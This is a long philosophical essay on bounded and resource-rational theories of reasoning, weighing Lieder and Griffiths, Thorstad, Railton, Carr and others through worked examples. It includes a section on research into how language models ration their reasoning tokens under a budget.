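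Lieder and Griffiths had anticipated part of this. In the original article they say that revising assumptions has dangers as well as benefits, and that assumptions about limits should ideally come from independent measurements. Where these aren't available, they say, one should judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour it wasn't designed to fit. In their reply to the commentaries, they add that optimality is a tool for finding good hypotheses about the mind, and that the method was never meant to prove people rational. Rahnev accepts that the method is useful for finding hypotheses, even about people who aren't resource-rational. But he points out that the original article sometimes claims more than this, as when it says that people's ways of deciding "appear to be surprisingly resource-rational".

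Testing a model on new behaviour does limit the researcher's freedom. If the person in the example stops after two adjustments, the penalty for each adjustment must be between 12.8 and 16 points. When the penalty for errors doubles, she should make five or six adjustments. If she still makes two, the researcher has to give up the explanation or claim that the penalty for adjusting rose at the same time.

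The researcher could find outright mistakes by independently measuring the value of the time an adjustment takes. Suppose a separate test shows that an adjustment takes the participant two seconds, and she could earn 3 points a second by moving on to the next question. Each adjustment then uses time worth 6 points, and she should have made six. By stopping after two, she gave up 37.8 points of accuracy to save time worth 24 points, a net loss of 13.8. Without the separate test, the researcher would have called the same behaviour optimal.

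Researchers could get such measures in several ways. Cvetomir Dimov suggests taking them from ACT-R, a computer model of the whole mind that accounts for behaviour in hundreds of tasks, so that nobody can adjust a limit to suit one experiment. Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin suggest studying children, whose limits change with age in ways that are fairly easy to estimate. They found that six- and seven-year-olds were as good as adults at combining what they had learned with what they saw when the task was simple enough. This supports the view that younger children do worse on harder versions because they have fewer mental resources, not because they lack the method.

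Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs would let researchers assume only one kind of limit, on how much information a mental channel can carry. This would greatly reduce researchers' freedom to choose which limits to assume. Lieder and Griffiths reply that some limits concern how much computation people can perform on the information they have. They are right, because a person can know the definition of π, which determines every digit, and still be unable to work out its remote digits.

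Researchers can adjust their assumptions about the environment as well as about how much effort thinking takes. Davis and Marcus ask why people can recognise hundreds of former schoolmates but forget a ten-digit passport number. Lieder and Griffiths answer that memory may be well adapted to the environment in which humans evolved, where remembering long numbers wasn't important. That may well be true, but it makes the environment a second free assumption, even harder to measure than the effort a mental operation takes. They also reply that a good strategy only has to do well on average, so individual blunders don't show that it's a bad one. This is a fair reply to a handful of anecdotes, but it wouldn't cover a mistake that people keep making in situations they often face.

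### Why the standard should count

Even if a study accounted properly for the demands of thinking and found that a person fell short of the best strategy, it would not settle whether she had reasoned badly. The philosopher Matteo Colombo asks why she ought to meet this standard. The usual arguments for maximising expected utility appeal to axioms on preferences, to sure losses or to accuracy, and he says it isn't obvious that they also support a standard that deducts for the demands of thinking. A defender could appeal to survival and reproduction instead, but would then need evidence that people who use the recommended strategies actually survive and reproduce more. Repeating the calculation that recommended those strategies would not provide it.

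The philosopher Christopher Kalbach accuses Lieder and Griffiths of deriving how people ought to think from how evolution happened to make them. He says their view implies that someone who believes the stars are fireflies stuck in the sky is managing his mental resources brilliantly, because the belief took no effort and does him no harm. He says it also implies that Galileo was irrational to spend years on the same question.

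Lieder and Griffiths reply that expected utility theory justifies the standard. A resource-rational mind is the one that best serves the agent's own utilities in the long run, within the agent's limits. This accounts for Galileo, who cared about the truth and so had good reason to spend years on it. It doesn't fully answer Colombo, because it assumes that the argument for using expected utility to judge acts also applies to ways of thinking.

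The reply also leaves some doubt about whose goals count. Lieder and Griffiths appeal to what mattered in the evolutionary past when they explain memory, but to Galileo's own values when they defend him. The two can conflict, for instance in someone who would gladly give up some of her skill with faces to remember numbers better. Icard avoids this problem by making every verdict conditional: a strategy is the best an agent can use, given its limits and a certain view of what it is for things to go well for it. A psychologist can use either kind of goal, as long as she says which. But a conditional verdict doesn't settle whether someone who uses another strategy is making a mistake, because that person may not share the goal.

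Colombo also asks how far someone can depart from the best strategy before it counts as an error. Lieder and Griffiths accept that people need heuristics for choosing heuristics, and that these will sometimes pick the wrong one. They propose to extend the theory to the choice of strategy, so that a poor strategy would count as an error only if the person could have used a better way of choosing. The same question would then apply to how people choose strategies, and researchers would have to measure how much thinking that choice takes.

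### Training a language model to think less

Researchers can count how much computation a language model uses. A reasoning model writes out its working in tokens, which are words or parts of words, before it answers. Users typically pay by the token and wait longer for a longer answer. Researchers can also limit the number of tokens directly, rather than infer a limit from behaviour.

In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, Nicolò De Sabbata and colleagues used the value of computation to train language models. Each model received a reward for reasoning that made the correct answer more probable, minus a penalty that grew with the length of the reasoning. The model generated several lines of reasoning for each question, and they trained it further on those with the highest reward. Across three models, this method used 20 to 37 per cent fewer tokens than two standard methods,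 with no overall loss of accuracy.

The reward depends on the correct answer, which is available only in training, so afterwards the model has to rely on what it has learned about which questions need more thought. The penalty for length is also fixed in advance, which makes sense if each question has its own token budget. When several questions share one budget, using a token on one leaves fewer for the others, so the right penalty depends on what the other questions are.

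Suppose question *i* is worth *v* points and the model has a probability *P*(*t*) of answering it correctly after *t* tokens. If further tokens on a question help less and less, the best way to divide a fixed budget satisfies

$$v_i \, P_i'(t_i) = \lambda$$

for every question that gets any tokens. In words, one more token should gain the same expected number of points, λ, wherever the model spends it. If 100 more tokens would raise the chance of solving a 10-point question by 2 percentage points, they gain 0.2 points on average. If they would raise the chance of solving a 4-point question by 4 percentage points, they gain only 0.16, so they should go to the first question.

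### Reasoning models sitting an exam

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported how reasoning models handle this problem. They made 150 mathematics exams, 50 each with 5, 10 and 20 questions. The model saw all the questions and their point values at once, and had one budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. It could take the questions in any order, skip some and return to others. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two larger DeepSeek models, V4 Flash and V4 Pro, but none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

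The models mostly worked from top to bottom. In the table, a correlation of 1 means two rankings match perfectly, −1 means they are exactly reversed, and 0 means they are unrelated. "Effort" is the number of tokens a model used on a question. The figures are averages over all seven models, except in the coverage row.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of work and printed order | +0.68 | +0.66 | +0.69 |
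| Effort and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Effort and points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Questions given substantial work (five open models) | 80% | 61% | 40% |

Later questions got less attention as the exams got longer, and the number of points a question was worth made almost no difference. In the 20-question exams, the open models used no tokens on about half of the questions, and V4 Flash used none on 69 per cent.

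A model can lose points by answering questions in order. Suppose it has 4,000 tokens to answer three questions. The first is worth 2 points and takes 3,000 tokens, the second is worth 10 and takes 1,500, and the third is worth 8 and takes 2,000. If the model works in order, it solves the first question, runs out of tokens on the second and gets 2 points. If it starts with the questions worth the most points per token, it solves the second and third and gets 18.

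Fan and colleagues tested whether models picked the questions with the most points per token. They had each model solve every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens, and used the number of tokens it took as an estimate of how many that model needed for the question. In exams with 10 questions, random point values and the easiest questions first, the questions that a model worked on overlapped with those offering the most points per token by 59 per cent, exactly what chance would give. They overlapped with the earliest questions by 76 per cent. The models spent about 32 per cent of their tokens on questions they had got wrong even with the large separate budget.

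The models did especially badly when the hardest questions came first and carried the fewest points. The two DeepSeek models still worked mostly in the printed order and scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the same questions were reversed. A second test, which asked four of the models to predict the output of short computer programs, showed the same pattern. In that test, the models followed the printed order almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99.

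Starting at the top isn't always a bad strategy for an agent with limited computation, since comparing the questions first would also use tokens. It works very well if the early questions are easy and valuable. The models may also have learned it because they mostly practised on one question at a time, which requires no rationing. But critics of resource-rational analysis warn about this kind of explanation, and here one can check it against a simple alternative.

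### Ways to impose rationing

The simplest alternative is to ignore what the questions are and divide the tokens equally, as the 1/*N* rule divides an investor's money. Fan and colleagues tested this by having each model answer every question separately with an equal share of the budget. On exams with 5 questions, the equal split scored 2.6 points lower on average than letting the model divide the tokens itself. With 10 questions there was almost no difference, and with 20 the equal split was better for all seven models, by 5.0 points on average. Part of this gain may come from seeing one question at a time, because other questions in the same prompt can interfere with the one a model is working on.

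The researchers also tried telling the models to plan, by saying that questions may differ in difficulty and in how much reasoning they need, and asking the models to allocate their budget wisely. With 20 questions, the share that the five open models worked on rose from 40 per cent under the basic instructions to 54 per cent. V4 Flash's share also rose, from 23 to 33 per cent, but V4 Pro's did not. However, working on more questions helps only if the model can solve the extra ones, and the instruction didn't lead the models to choose better questions. In the open models the correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08, and V4 Pro followed the printed order more closely than before.

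Other groups are trying to train the skill. Fan and colleagues describe a 2026 method called ROI-Reasoning, which trains a model to decide whether to solve or skip each question under a total limit on tokens. The model takes the questions in a fixed order, so it must decide whether to use tokens on a question before it reaches the later ones. Another 2026 method, by Zhiyuan Zhai and colleagues, learns a policy that sets a separate budget for each question. As with the equal split, the model doesn't set the budgets while it is reasoning, but harder or more promising questions can get more tokens.

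### Predicting difficulty and acting on the prediction

A model may ration its thinking badly because it can't predict which questions it will be able to solve, or because it can predict this but doesn't use the prediction. The exams provide some evidence of the second problem. The points were printed next to each question, so the model didn't have to predict them. When the researchers assigned points at random, the questions with more points were no harder on average. To maximise its score, a model should have given those questions priority, but the models barely did.

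The evidence about difficulty is less clear. The models spent more tokens on harder questions but showed little tendency to take the easier ones first. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models react to difficulty once they are working on a question and don't plan for it. That could be because they made no forecast of difficulty, made a bad one or ignored a good one. It is equally unclear why the models spent tokens on questions they couldn't solve. They may not have known that they would fail, or they may have continued despite having good reason to give up.

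One could separate the two problems by asking a model before the exam how many tokens each question will take and how likely it is to answer correctly. Suppose the best possible division of the budget would score 80, the best plan based on the model's forecasts would score 70, and the model actually scores 50. Bad forecasts then account for 10 of the lost points, and failure to act on the forecasts accounts for the other 20.

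Researchers have studied how models plan their work and how they carry it out separately. TRIAGE, a 2026 test by Zabir Al Nazi and Shubhashis Roy Dipta, scores a plan that the model commits to before it starts, whereas Fan and colleagues looked at what models do while they work. Running both tests on the same exams would show whether poor forecasts or failure to follow them is the larger problem. If the forecasts are the larger problem, the model needs better training in judging what it can solve. If the forecasts are good but the model doesn't follow them, a simple program could stop work on each question when the planned tokens run out.

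## Judging the acts that good heuristics produce

Someone who chooses her heuristics well will still sometimes do something foolish. A heuristic saves effort by ignoring information, and occasionally that information would have changed her choice. In those cases, it is unclear whether she acted rationally.

### The room six miles away

The traveller who books the first hotel room that meets her requirements has a sensible rule. Thorstad imagines that she finds a room for 100 dollars that exceeds most of her requirements and has an excellent rewards programme, but is six miles away when her limit is five. She rejects it and ends up in a barely acceptable room near the top of her price range. Under her rule, every price below 150 dollars is equally good, the rewards programme has no weight because it isn't on her list, and a lower price can't make up for the extra mile.

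Suppose the room she rejected was worth 70 dollars more to her than the one she took. By expected utility, she should have booked it, and if someone pointed this out, she would probably change her booking. Her method was still good, because comparing every room would have taken an evening she values at 60 dollars to find a room worth, on average, only 40 dollars more. She also had no reason to expect her method to do worse than usual this time.

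Her choice looks irrational because she had already read the listing. Nobody could fault her for missing a bargain further down the list, because she didn't know it was there. Under a slightly better rule, she would compare the room she is about to book with the best one she has rejected. That takes a minute and would have caught this mistake, but it would miss others, and each further check takes more time. Even the best rule available to her will sometimes lead to an act that looks irrational given what she knew.

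The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth. Taken literally, this is close to a contradiction, since the rational thing to do can't also be irrational.

### Letting the act inherit its status

Simon avoids the contradiction by defining behaviour as rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. By this definition, the traveller's booking is rational because satisficing was an appropriate way to choose. Most theorists of bounded rationality have followed him.

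Thorstad tests this answer on a well-known puzzle. Someone buys a bat and a ball for \$1.10, and the price of the bat is \$1.00 more than that of the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, many highly intelligent people say 10 cents. But then the bat would cost \$1.10 and the two together \$1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. The usual explanation is that people replace "\$1.00 more" with "\$1.00" and subtract it from \$1.10.

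People seem to sense when a tempting answer may be wrong. They take longer to answer, and feel less sure, than on a version of the problem with no tempting wrong answer. They then have to decide whether to check their quick answer. Suppose answers given with this much doubt are wrong one time in 20, a mistake loses a dollar, and checking takes effort worth 10 cents. Not checking loses 5 cents on average, so it is the better policy, even though it lets some wrong answers through.

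By Simon's definition, someone who follows this policy and answers "10 cents" is rational, and so is a small bet on that answer. Thorstad objects that the definition hides what went wrong, because the person managed her thinking well but reasoned badly about the ball. The experiments support only part of his description, since they show that people notice a risk of error but not that they check as often as they should. Still, his objection only requires that such a case could occur.

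Anyone who answers 10 cents could find the mistake with a single addition. A defender of Simon could reply that the answer is merely false, like the belief of someone who trusts a misprinted timetable, but that person couldn't have found the misprint by thinking harder about what she had read.

Simon's definition also has trouble with good acts that follow bad deliberation. Suppose another traveller spends a week comparing every hotel in the city and books the best room. If an act is rational only when it results from appropriate deliberation, her booking is irrational, even though no other booking would have been better.

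### Settling for good enough

Another way to defend the first traveller's booking is to lower the standard for acts. A shopper choosing a vinegar can easily find one that is affordable and has the right flavour. If rationality requires the best bottle, she must either spend half an hour choosing or risk getting it wrong. The philosopher Michael Slote proposed in 1984 that an act can be right if it is good enough, even when a better one is available. The shopper's purchase and the traveller's booking both meet this standard.

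An agent who uses satisficing as a search rule stops at a good enough option because looking further takes effort. Slote's standard also permits settling for less when getting more would take no effort. In his test case, a woman puts her home on the market at a price that satisfies her. She could get more with no added delay or uncertainty, but she says a satisfactory price is good enough. Thorstad thinks her choice seems permissible only because it is hard to imagine a higher price without some drawback, such as a slower sale or greedy relatives. If she really could get another 10,000 dollars with no drawback, she could at least give it to charity.

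The lower standard also conflicts with how people respond to their own mistakes. When they learn that they have booked the wrong room or borrowed too much, they may defend how they decided, but they usually take back the decision. If a satisfactory choice were fully rational, they would have no reason to take it back.

Some choices fall below any reasonable threshold for being good enough. Researchers have argued that poor people borrow too much partly because they sensibly give most of their attention to urgent problems. Thorstad imagines a mother who is busy at work and preoccupied with paying for food and electricity and educating her children. She takes out too large a loan, can't repay it, and her family is evicted. Taking the loan wasn't a good enough choice, even if she divided her attention as well as anyone in her position could.

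A lower standard is also hard to set. Cherniak proposed that a minimally rational agent sometimes eliminates some of the inconsistencies in her beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who removed a few inconsistencies, and only on Tuesdays, would meet this condition.

### Judging each level directly

Under level separation, Thorstad judges the act and the deliberation separately, each by a maximising standard. A booking is rational if no other booking has a higher expected utility, and a way of searching is rational if no other way has a higher expected utility. Time and effort count only when judging the search. So the traveller searched rationally and booked irrationally. Knight's contradiction disappears because one verdict is about the search and the other is about the booking.

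| Case | Act inherits its status from deliberation | Good enough is enough | Level separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller takes the worse room | rational | rational | rational search, irrational booking |
| Traveller compares hotels for a week and finds the best room | irrational | rational | irrational search, rational booking |
| Home-seller turns down free money | depends on how she decided | rational | irrational |
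| Mother takes out the loan | rational | irrational | rational use of attention, irrational loan |

Thorstad adds that theorists should give procedures at least as much emphasis as acts. He thinks people who call the traveller's booking rational are trying to defend her method and go too far. His view also explains how psychologists can call heuristics sensible while documenting the errors they cause.

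Ethics has a close parallel. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) separates the criterion of right action from the method a person uses to decide. His criterion is that an act is right if it would do the most good of all the acts available. Someone who accepts this need not calculate consequences, because calculating may do less good. Suppose that in emergencies a rescuer who acts at once saves 80 people in 100, while one who stops to think saves 60 because help often comes too late. A rescuer should then train herself to act at once, since she can't train herself to do so only in the cases where it is best. Some of the 20 people she loses would have lived if she had stopped to think, and in those cases her act is wrong by Railton's criterion even though her disposition is the best one to have.

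In Railton's main example, Juan and his wife Linda live apart and usually meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip. Railton supposes that putting the fare towards a well in a drought-stricken village would have done more good, even counting the effects on the marriage. Juan knows this and goes anyway. The trip is therefore wrong. But a man who would have sent the money might be less devoted to Linda, more cynical and more self-centred, and might do less good over his life, so Juan should have a character that sometimes leads him to act wrongly.

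The philosopher Robert Adams proposed an ethical counterpart to Simon's definition, in which our duty is whatever the most useful kind of conscience would demand of us. Railton rejects this because that conscience may sometimes demand an act with worse consequences.

Railton holds that someone can fairly be criticised for acting on a disposition she was told to have, because a better act was available. Juan could have stayed at home if he had tried. The traveller could likewise have booked the room six miles away. Railton allows for rare exceptions, in which departing from a good disposition even once would destroy it, and it is then doubtful that departing from it is right.

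A harder problem for level separation is which credences to use to calculate an act's expected utility. Suppose someone can win a prize by naming a remote digit of π. If we use coherent credences, the only rational act is to name the right digit, so nearly everyone who guesses is irrational, which is too harsh to be much use as criticism. If we use her own credence of one tenth in each digit, any guess is rational. But then it is also rational for someone who is confident that the ball costs 10 cents to bet on it, and Thorstad wants to call that bet irrational.

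We could judge an act by the credences that the person would have reached with a little more thought. We could then criticise the bet on the ball, which takes only one addition to check, and excuse the guess about π, which would take computing a remote digit. But then the verdict on the act depends on how much effort the thinking takes, which level separation was supposed to prevent. Level separation works best in cases like the hotel booking, where the agent already has the information and would see the better option as soon as she compared the two.

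### Blame and advice

Thorstad says the mother is blameworthy for taking out the loan, at least in the eyes of her family, and infers that she must have acted irrationally. This is the weakest part of his argument. As Railton notes, saying that an act is wrong is different from saying that we should blame the person who did it. If the mother divided her attention as well as she could, her family can regret the loan without blaming her.

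Excuses usually depend on how someone came to act. *Reasoning with heuristics* (Karlan 2021) gives the example of serving someone petrol instead of gin. Whether you have a good excuse depends on whether you justifiably believed it was gin. Level separation can accommodate this by treating the loan as a mistake and the mother's reasonable use of her attention as her excuse. By Simon's definition, the loan was rational, so she needs no excuse.

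The difference could affect who gets help. Suppose a government houses people unless they lost their homes through their own irrational choices. Officials would turn the mother away if they looked at the loan, but would house her if they looked at how she allocated her attention. Thorstad's emphasis on procedures supports the second approach.

Good advice to the traveller depends on when she gets it. Before she starts, a friend should recommend the quick search. If he is watching when she rejects the better room, he should tell her to book it. Afterwards he should tell her to keep her method, unless the mistake is common. If it happens in one search in five, she loses 14 dollars per search on average, and a minute spent comparing her choice with the best rejected room is clearly worthwhile. The friend has no grounds for calling the booking a mistake under Simon's definition, or under Slote's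 once she has found an acceptable room.

### One kind of rationality or two

Experiments show that people often break the rules of logic and probability. *Inquiry under bounds (Part 2)* describes two reactions, blaming the agent and blaming the theory. It suggests we should sometimes blame the theory, because the traditional rules are the same for "toddlers, teenagers, thirty-somethings and toads", whose minds are very different.

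Thorstad's *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* (2023) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of this criticism. The weak version holds that ideal and bounded rationality are compatible kinds of assessment. Someone who doesn't know a remote digit of π falls short of ideal rationality but may be perfectly rational for a person with her limits. The strong version holds that only bounded rationality is rationality, and that her ignorance isn't a failure of rationality.

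Thorstad leans towards the strong reading. Nobody thinks there is a second kind of rational action that ignores the limits of human bodies, on which you ought to lift a five-ton boulder. He sees no more reason to invent a kind of rational thought that ignores the limits of human minds. But the strong reading fits awkwardly with level separation, the view that acts and beliefs have their own standards, whatever deliberation produced them. Thorstad says that judging beliefs and inquiry separately implies that the traditional norms for belief are incomplete, whereas Simon's approach implies that they may be false. The weak reading requires only that these norms be incomplete.

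The philosopher Jennifer Carr defends ideal theory in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, arguing that any claim about what someone ought to do depends on a ranking of possibilities and on which circumstances we hold fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both claims are true and rely on the same library rules. Similarly, you ought never to forget your evidence, but given that you have forgotten some, your credences ought to fit what you remember. Ideal and bounded theories use the same ranking, but bounded theories also hold some human limits fixed.

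The library example supports the ideal less than it seems to, because Kerry could have set out earlier, while nobody could ever have known everything that follows from their beliefs.

Carr says that "ideal epistemology is the only game in town" for anyone who wants a theory of fundamental norms. She objects that bounded standards depend on convention and context.

### Convention and context

Carr's main example of convention is a fictional version of the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who concludes in a single step from the basic axioms of arithmetic that every natural number is the sum of four squares (for instance, 7 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1). The inference is valid, so it can never lead from truth to falsehood, yet most people would call it a lucky guess. Drawing on the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci, she explains this by people's reliance on what others tell them. They do better if they share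 rules of reasoning, but they can only manage a small set. Many small sets would work equally well, so a community's choice among them is a convention, like which side of the road to drive on.

Thorstad replies that the conventions come from Dogramaci's account of what such judgements are for. A theorist of bounded rationality can instead tell each person to think in whatever way will make her own beliefs most accurate, given what she can do. This requires no agreement with anyone else, and it would let Lagrange use his leap if he could do so reliably. The reply is good, and it also applies to bounded optimality, because the machine, the environment and the utilities determine which programs are best.

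The charge about context is harder to answer. People usually accept limited memory and slow processing as excuses, but not unreliable heuristics, delusional reasoning or overconfidence about one's driving. Carr finds no principled way to distinguish the two groups. Many biases are as universal as limited memory, and people can improve their memory and logic with practice, just as they can reduce a bias.

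Thorstad proposes holding fixed a person's cognitive architecture, the features of her mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. This includes the capacity of working memory but not the beliefs in it at any moment. The distinction sorts most of Carr's examples as she describes them. Thorstad argues that people can't change their architecture at the moment of choice. But they often can't drop an ingrained bias at that moment either, so his argument has to depend on architectural limits being constant across tasks.

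Even a perfect account of an agent's architecture would not settle whether a heuristic is good, because that also depends on the environment and on how much her time is worth. The traveller's quick search is better than the full comparison only if she values her evening at more than 40 dollars. This dependence is harmless as long as the theorist states it, just as a car's fuel consumption is still a fact about the car even though it depends on speed.

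Ideal theory also involves arbitrary choices. In one of Carr's examples, one person becomes 80 per cent confident that all quokkas (small marsupials) have black noses only after seeing 23 with black noses and none without, while another needs only 19. Carr treats a community's choice between such standards as a convention. But this choice has nothing to do with limited minds, since two ideal agents with different starting credences would differ in the same way. Leike and Hutter's results about AIXI show how badly such a choice can turn out. Carr acknowledges in a note that some theories of ideal rationality might then count as partly nonideal. Coherence and the rule for updating on evidence don't depend on convention, but they determine very little about what to believe without starting credences.

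*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) argues, in reply to Carr, that idealised theory can't establish robust norms on its own, because someone has to confirm that its central results also hold in other settings.

### What an agent can do

Theorists of bounded rationality often appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can". In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground. Beth can't lift it, so she seems to have no duty to do so, although she may have a duty to phone for help. By the same reasoning, nobody has a duty to check 140 beliefs for consistency by brute force.

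The principle is less secure for beliefs. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued in 1985 that the attitude that best fits a person's evidence is the justified one, even if she can't adopt it. Suppose a mother's evidence clearly shows that her son committed a crime, but she is psychologically unable to assess it. Many people would say she ought to believe he is guilty. Feldman and Conee also pointed out that a teacher may set a standard for an A that most students can't reach. This example is weaker, since a standard that no student could reach would be unreasonable.

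The meaning of "can" is also very flexible. Carr is right both when she says that she can grasp her ankles from a standing backbend, since her skeleton permits it and she would just need a few years of stretching, and when she says that she can't, since she would fall on her face if she tried now.

The principle therefore settles less than its users hope. The traveller could compare every room in an evening, so the principle doesn't excuse her from doing it. Her excuse is that the comparison isn't worth the time. She could also have booked the room six miles away with a click, so the principle doesn't excuse her from that either. With the digit of π, the principle gives different results for the act and the procedure. She can say any of the ten digits, including the right one, but she can't reliably pick the right one without computing it, so it would be unreasonable to require that of her.

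### The ideal as a standard and as a target

In *Epistemology Idealized* (2013), the philosopher Robert Pasnau proposes first describing the best state of knowledge that humans could hope to achieve, then charting how people ordinarily fall short of it. His ideal is a target that takes human limits into account. Thorstad prefers to treat an ideal as a standard, which ranks the options a person has without describing a perfect state. An example is the instruction to use the most reliable rule of inference available to you.

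A target that ignores human limits is especially hard to use once people know their own weaknesses. Daoust's *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals* uses an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, who studied philosophy and cares about discrimination. About 80 per cent judged her more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This judgment cannot be correct, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose a participant learns of her mistake and decides to leave probability problems to other people.

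To measure how close this participant now is to the ideal, we would have to compare her with an ideal agent who has the same knowledge. But she knows that she gets probabilities wrong, and an ideal agent can't know this about itself, because it would be false. Daoust concludes that she has no ideal counterpart. We could compare her only with the probability axioms, which apply whatever someone knows, but that leaves out most of what ideal theory requires.

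An agent should compare her options using what she knows, including what she knows about her own failings. If she gets a certain kind of question right 20 per cent of the time and a statistician she could ask gets it right 95 per cent of the time, she should ask the statistician.

Karlan keeps the ideal as the measure of good reasoning but still recommends heuristics. He imagines an ideal adviser who wants you to reach the most accurate conclusions you can. She bases her advice on what you can accomplish with each strategy, not on what she would do herself, and she knows that you would carry out the ideal rules badly.

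Suppose a calculation gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time when done perfectly. It takes ten steps, you have a 4 per cent chance of a slip at each, and after any slip you are right half of the time. You will finish without a slip about 66 per cent of the time, so you will be right about 70 per cent of the time overall. If a heuristic is right 72 per cent of the time, the adviser will recommend it. If you had a computer that could do the calculation without slips, she would recommend using that instead.

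Karlan calls this a local rational maximum, the most rational a limited reasoner can be, even though perfect reasoning would be more accurate. He regards reaching it as an achievement, not merely an excuse, because the heuristics he has in mind are quite accurate in ordinary environments. He also warns that they are much less accurate elsewhere, whereas valid deduction from true premises works everywhere. But he overstates the evidence when he concludes that typical human reasoning is about as rational as it can be. People wait too long in the moving-dots task and stop adjusting too early for reasons unrelated to time.

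The adviser is useful only if she sticks to recommending strategies. If she has seen the hotel listings, she could name the best room, and if she knows the digit of π, she could say it. Neither answer would help the traveller decide how to search or whether to compute the digit.

### Expected utility at the second level

Most theories of second-order choice still use expected utility as their criterion, although researchers on ecological rationality usually rank heuristics by predictive accuracy. Bounded optimality ranks programs by expected utility, and Thorstad ranks ways of deliberating by the same standard. These theories treat bounded rationality as normative decision theory applied to a different set of options.

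Because the criterion is the same, most objections to it apply at both levels. Someone who can't rank a career in medicine against a career in music doesn't satisfy the axioms of expected utility. If one way of choosing between them would lead her to medicine and the other to music, asking which way is better doesn't help her. If both would lead to the same career, she can at least use the quicker way.
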